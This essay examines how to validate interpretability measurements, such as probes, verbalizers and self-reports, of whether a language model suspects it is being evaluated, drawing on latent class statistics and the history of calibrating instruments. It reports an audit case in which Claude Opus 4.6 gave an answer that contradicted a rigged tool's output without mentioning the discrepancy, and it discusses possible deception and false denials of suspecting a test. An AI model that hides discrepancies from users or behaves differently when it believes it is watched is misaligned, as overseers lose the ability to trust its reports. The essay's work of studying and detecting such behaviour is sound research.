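*A*₁₂ = P(both yes) − P(1 yes) × P(2 yes) = *p*(1 − *p*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂

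The data give this number for each of the three pairs, and combining them isolates one measure:

*A*₁₂ × *A*₁₃ / *A*₂₃ = *p*(1 − *p*) × *J*₁²

A measure therefore scores well if it agrees with the other two more than they agree with each other. The share of cases in which all three answers are yes is the last piece of information needed to determine *p*. Pepe and Janes (2005) derived equivalent formulas in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* to show what the usual software does with the data.

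Now suppose that two of the measures share errors. Take the worked example, in which the state is present in 30 percent of cases, let the tool be a probe, and add a verbalizer with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 85 percent. The verbalizer is a copy of the model, so it tends to make the same mistakes as the model's report, with a covariance of 0.10 when the state is present and 0.03 when it is absent. The probe's errors are independent of both. A researcher who assumes that all the errors are independent gets these estimates:

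| | True sensitivity, specificity | Estimated sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe** | 80%, 90% | 70%, 84% |
| **Report** | 60%, 95% | 77%, 99% |
| **Verbalizer** | 70%, 85% | 87%, 89% |

The probe's true *J* is the highest of the three, but its estimated *J* is the lowest. The calculation treats the mistakes that the report and the verbalizer share as agreement about the state, and it lowers the probe's estimate because the probe doesn't share them. The estimates also reproduce all eight totals exactly, so the researcher can't detect the problem from the data.

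Pepe and Janes give a real example with 666 subjects who had taken three hearing tests. A definitive test had also shown who was impaired, so the researchers could compare the latent class estimates with the truth. The estimated share with impaired hearing was 54 percent, but the true share was 42 percent. Every test looked better than it was, and the first test's specificity was estimated at 87 percent instead of 60. For the 207 subjects who were positive on all three tests, the estimated chance of impairment was 99 percent, but only 63 percent of them were impaired.

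With only three measures, the data can't show whether the errors are independent, and Pepe and Janes strongly advise against using the method in that case. With four or more, researchers can fit models that allow for some dependence. But Pepe and Janes cite work by Albert and Dodd showing that the data usually can't distinguish one pattern of dependence from another, and that different patterns lead to very different estimates.

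Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997), in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, were more optimistic. They found that the bias from dependent errors is often fairly small, though it can be more serious when the condition is rare and the tests have low specificity. The simulations in *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) also showed little bias in general, even when something other than the disease had a moderate effect on both tests. These results are reassuring when dependence is weak, but a verbalizer and a self-report that come from copies of the same network may well be strongly dependent. A model also probably rarely suspects that it is being tested in ordinary use, and the bias can be more serious for rare conditions.

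Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, recommend the method but show how much one assumption can change the result. In their example, 200 subjects each take three tests. The estimated share with the disease is 36.2 percent if the model allows for correlation between two of the tests in diseased subjects, and 18.3 percent if it assumes all three are independent. They advise fitting several models and choosing the one the data support best, which is sensible but can't help when two models fit equally well.

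### Two measures in two populations

A researcher with only two measures can estimate their error rates by using both on two groups, as *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows. Each group supplies three independent totals, which gives six totals for six unknowns: the share of positive cases in each group and the sensitivity and specificity of each measure. The two shares must differ, the measures' errors must be independent of each other, and each measure must have the same error rates in both groups. The equations also have a second solution with "present" and "absent" swapped, so the researcher has to assume that at least one measure is better than chance.

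Hui and Walter tried it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second were infected, and that the newer test missed 3.1 percent of infections. In the sanatorium study, laboratory cultures had confirmed tuberculosis in 362 patients, and the newer test missed 3.3 percent of them. The two miss rates agree closely, but this comparison doesn't check for false alarms.

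The assumption of equal error rates would be hard to defend for evaluations and ordinary use, though they look like a natural pair of groups because a model should suspect it is being tested more often in evaluations. Evaluations differ from ordinary conversations in format, length and subject, and any of these may affect a tool's error rates. For example, the probes for the model that marks recognised evaluations with § did much better on some sets of prompts than on others. Lewis and Torgerson make the same point about medicine, where a diagnostic test's accuracy depends on the population.

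Correlated errors are as serious a problem here as they are with three measures. Allowing for them raises the number of unknowns from six to eight, with still only six numbers to determine them. Suppose a researcher ignores the correlations and applies the method to the report and the tool from the earlier example of shared errors, with covariances of 0.10 and 0.04. The tool appears to have a sensitivity of 97 percent and a specificity of 96 percent, when the true figures are 80 and 90. The report appears to have a sensitivity of 73 percent and a specificity of nearly 100 percent, when the true figures are 60 and 95. Any two groups with different shares give the same wrong estimates, so adding a third group of the same kind would only seem to confirm them.

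### Should measures of different states disagree?

Latent class estimation finds whatever the measures have in common, which may not be the state the researcher had in mind. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a test for this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compares all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more than measures of different traits by different methods. Preferably, they should also agree more than measures of different traits by the same method. The pattern of correlations between traits should also be the same for every method.

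One of their examples concerns attitudes towards fathers, bosses and peers, which researchers measured by interview and with a checklist. In the interviews, attitudes towards fathers and bosses had a correlation of 0.64, but much of this must have come from the interview itself. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other with the checklist, the correlation was only 0.08 or 0.19, depending on which was measured which way. Without the checklist, the interviews might have seemed to confirm that people have a general attitude towards authority. The two measures of attitudes towards bosses had a correlation of −0.10, so they apparently didn't measure the same thing. Only the two measures of attitudes towards fathers agreed reasonably well, at 0.40.

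Self-reports did badly in another of their examples. Officers rated their own leadership on 11 characteristics, and their subordinates rated them on the same 11. For 10 of these, the officers' and subordinates' ratings agreed no better than at least one pair of ratings of different characteristics.

The same table would be useful for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. A prompt can seem artificial without seeming like a test, so a researcher could ask the model about both and train a separate probe for each. The correlations might look like this (the numbers are invented):

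| | Report: artificial | Probe: test | Probe: artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report: test** | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| **Report: artificial** | | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| **Probe: test** | | | 0.75 |

The reports of suspicion agree almost as well with the probe for artificiality as with the probe for suspicion, so the 0.45 is no evidence of suspicion in particular. A researcher who had measured only suspicion might conclude that the probe confirmed the reports. The emotion ratings in *Don't Ask*, which were less specific than the probes, had a similar problem.

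Campbell and Fiske also treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between two very similar methods shows that a measurement is repeatable, while agreement between very different methods is evidence that it measures the right thing. Two SAEs trained from different random starting points are close to being the same method, so their agreement mainly shows repeatability. *Case Study* includes a table for SAE features that covers two training runs, probes and an analysis of the model's weights, but can fill in only the comparison between the two runs.

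Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared SAE features with a verbalizer and found strong agreement, but they note that agreement is hard to measure precisely because the verbalizer's claims tend to be more specific than the features. For example, a broad feature for testing would support the claim that the model suspects it is being tested, but also the claim that it is helping someone write a test. The agreement is difficult to interpret without a count of how often features support claims about the wrong state.

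### The rigged calculator

During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used two methods to examine one case, in which a user asked Opus to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus's instructions said that the user couldn't see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately. Opus answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

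The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and then used this answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was still reading the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the 91 features contributed more.

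The verbalizer is a language model that can fill gaps with a plausible story, whereas the graph adds up numerical contributions from features and can't invent one. The graph also estimates influence on the answer, which a description of a single activation doesn't do. Despite these differences, their errors aren't fully independent, because both methods analyze the same run of the same model and depend on tools that only approximate its activations. The researchers also used the graph to check a hypothesis they already had, and this may have affected which features they considered important.

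A reader could have guessed most of the explanation from the transcript alone. Opus gave the correct answer when the tool gave a wrong one, so it had presumably done the sum itself. But the transcript doesn't show whether Opus calculated 491 while reading the problem or only after the tool's answer looked wrong. The graph's main contribution is evidence for the first possibility, since the "91" features were active before the tool call. A further test would be to suppress those features while Opus reads the problem and check whether it then reports 492.

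The methods give weaker evidence on whether Opus meant to deceive the user. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned deception and an incorrect result only at the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Opus noticed the discrepancy without having planned to hide it. That may be right, but the verbalizer also failed to mention suspicion that Opus stated openly in the blackmail test, so the lack of any mention of deception at earlier tokens is weak evidence that Opus had no plan. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from but doesn't test the account of Opus's intentions, and a reader could easily mistake the methods' agreement about 491 for evidence about those intentions.

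### Three manipulations and a rival explanation

For suspicion of a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on how the share of flagged transcripts changed under three manipulations.

In the comparison of evaluations with ordinary use, 4 percent of real coding sessions were flagged, and this rate was treated as a rough level of background noise. But with only 50 sessions, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so an evaluation with a flag rate slightly above 5 percent doesn't clearly exceed the background rate.

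Next they steered Opus. They took the difference between its activations on two matched prompts, one saying it was being tested and one control, and added or subtracted this difference at every layer. With the difference scaled to a tenth of the typical size of an activation, steering towards testing increased the share of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away reduced it. This happened even in evaluations where Opus never voiced any suspicion. They also looked again at earlier transcripts from nine evaluations in which researchers had steered Opus away from the idea of a test. Six had almost no flags to begin with, and in the other three, flags became steadily rarer as the steering got stronger.

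In the third comparison, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four candidates it was. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

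In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside Opus distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use. They object that none of the manipulations shows that this is a belief about being tested, because a representation of benchmark formatting, or of how artificial a prompt is, would change in the same direction each time.

The objection is convincing for the first and third comparisons. A multiple-choice question is both more artificial and more like a test than a message from a chemist, and rewriting it reduces both qualities. The steering result is harder to explain by formatting, because the researchers steered with a difference between two matched prompts, one of which mentioned testing. But that difference could represent testing as a topic. The verbalizer probably read the steered activations, which would include the added direction.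 If so, its descriptions show that it can put that direction into words, not that Opus suspected a test.

A program that read only the text would probably have passed two of the three checks. The researchers had a separate Claude model compare the original and rewritten prompts, and it often judged the rewritten ones more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably also score highly on their other tests of how informative the descriptions are. They use those tests only to compare verbalizers with one another, not to show that the verbalizer is better than other methods.

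As they acknowledge, the share of flagged transcripts isn't calibrated. One reason is that one description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If each description has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, and the false alarms are independent, 5 percent of transcripts will have at least one. If the chance is 1 percent, 39 percent will. A small change in the verbalizer's false-alarm rate could therefore change the figure a lot, even if what Opus suspects stays the same.

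### Calibrating an instrument without a trusted standard

In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins called this difficulty the experimenter's regress and described how physicists had faced it with gravitational waves. Joseph Weber reported around 1969 that he had detected the waves with large aluminium bars, but other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Physicists couldn't tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves for it to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector.

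Weber's critics tried to break the circle by feeding pulses of known energy into the bars. Collins pointed out that this helps only if the pulses are enough like real gravitational waves. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the critics had reasonable grounds for rejecting Weber's claim because they had other evidence, including an error in one of his computer programs. Collins's doubt about the pulses also applies to concept injection, since an injected suspicion may not resemble one the model forms by itself.

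Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, gives a more encouraging example in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early makers of thermometers couldn't check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, because that required a thermometer they already trusted. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault instead tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. Agreement of this kind can't prove that a type of instrument is accurate, but disagreement shows that at least some of its readings are wrong.

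Researchers could apply Regnault's test to verbalizers by training several on the same model with different warm starts and comparing their claims about the same activation. The two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one started with ordinary summaries and the other with deliberately false ones, reconstructed activations almost equally well, but they would probably fail this test.

Chang also describes how measurement can improve step by step from an unreliable start. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sensations of hot and cold. Once the instruments were good enough, people used them to correct those sensations, for instance when the same water felt warm to one hand and cool to the other. Researchers could similarly check a probe against self-reports that are very likely to be right, such as those given when the instructions say plainly that the model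 is being tested, and then use the probe to question reports in less obvious cases. Thermometer makers had melting ice and boiling water as reference points that anyone could reproduce. Telling a model that it is being tested may be the nearest equivalent, but the model might not believe it.

Research on human introspection suggests calibrating each kind of report separately. Šekrst and Geld review experiments on choice blindness, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs. Many people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The experimenters could identify these false reports because they had recorded the original choice. In a later version with a brain-computer interface, Rebouillat and colleagues found that people's reports drew on both internal evidence about their decision and what the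 experimenters told them. They also found that misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

The way a researcher asks also matters. Šekrst and Geld cite an analysis of 94 studies by Fox and colleagues, in which asking people to think aloud had no detectable average effect on how accurately they did a task, but asking them to describe or explain their thinking changed their performance. The philosopher Maja Spener's *Calibrating Introspection* (2015) suggests looking for skills that people could exercise successfully only if certain introspective judgements were reliable. For example, people choosing between lenses at an optician's would leave with the wrong glasses if they couldn't tell which lens looked sharper. OLMo's ability to say which of nine sentences researchers had altered in its activations is a skill of this type. It supports the model's reports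 about such changes much more strongly than its reports about its motives.

### A procedure for checking one denial

Suppose a model declines to delete important files during a coding task and later says that it didn't suspect a test, but a verbalizer's descriptions mention one. Before looking at more readings, the researchers should write down what each explanation predicts. They need prompts that separate suspicion from artificiality and from testing as a topic:

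| Prompt | If the readings follow suspicion | If they follow artificiality | If they follow the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contrived test that never mentions testing** | High | High | Low |
| **Contrived puzzle that a user wrote for fun** | Low | High | Low |
| **Real work, with a notice that it is an evaluation** | High | Low | High |
| **Real request for help with designing a test** | Low | Low | High |

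Researchers should measure the errors of every method, including the self-report, on cases with known answers, such as models trained to mark their suspicions or activations with an injected concept. They should measure these errors separately for each kind of prompt. If a method gives no false alarms in 300 cases where the state being tested for is absent, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 1 percent, though even that may be too high if the state is rare. These cases with known answers also show how often two methods fail together, which latent class estimation would otherwise have to assume.

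A second language model should read each transcript, without any readings from inside the first model, and answer the same question as the verbalizer. If both flag the same conversations, the verbalizer's descriptions may contain nothing beyond the text. The most informative cases are those where the two disagree and the correct answer is known.

Researchers should choose additional methods that differ from those they already use. A second verbalizer copied from the same model would add little. A probe would add more if its labels didn't come from the model's own reports or from Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking. It helps to list what each pair of methods shares, such as weights, training text, labels or the program that grades the output. Under the strict standard Šekrst and Geld propose, a check is independent only if the verbalizer's training could never have adapted to it.

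An intervention on the original model comes closest to meeting that standard. The researchers could remove the direction that the probe detects and rerun the coding task many times with the same prompt. As controls, they could separately remove random directions of the same size and the direction for artificiality. If the model deletes files more often after the first removal than in either control, suspicion probably influenced its behaviour and the denial is probably false. If its behaviour doesn't change, the model may still have suspected a test without acting on it. The denial would remain in doubt, but there would be less reason to discount the model's good behaviour.

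Finally, researchers should publish every pattern of answers, not just the rate of agreement. Yes-or-no answers from a self-report, a verbalizer, a probe and a reader of the transcript can form 16 patterns, and researchers should give the count for each one under each kind of prompt. They should also examine a random sample of the cases where all four answers were no, since shared errors would otherwise stay hidden. Šekrst and Geld add that researchers should report claims about what an activation does separately from claims that only identify it, and should mark the claims about what it does as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. With the full counts, anyone who doubts that the errors are independent can repeat the calculation with a different assumption and see whether the conclusion about the model's denial changes.
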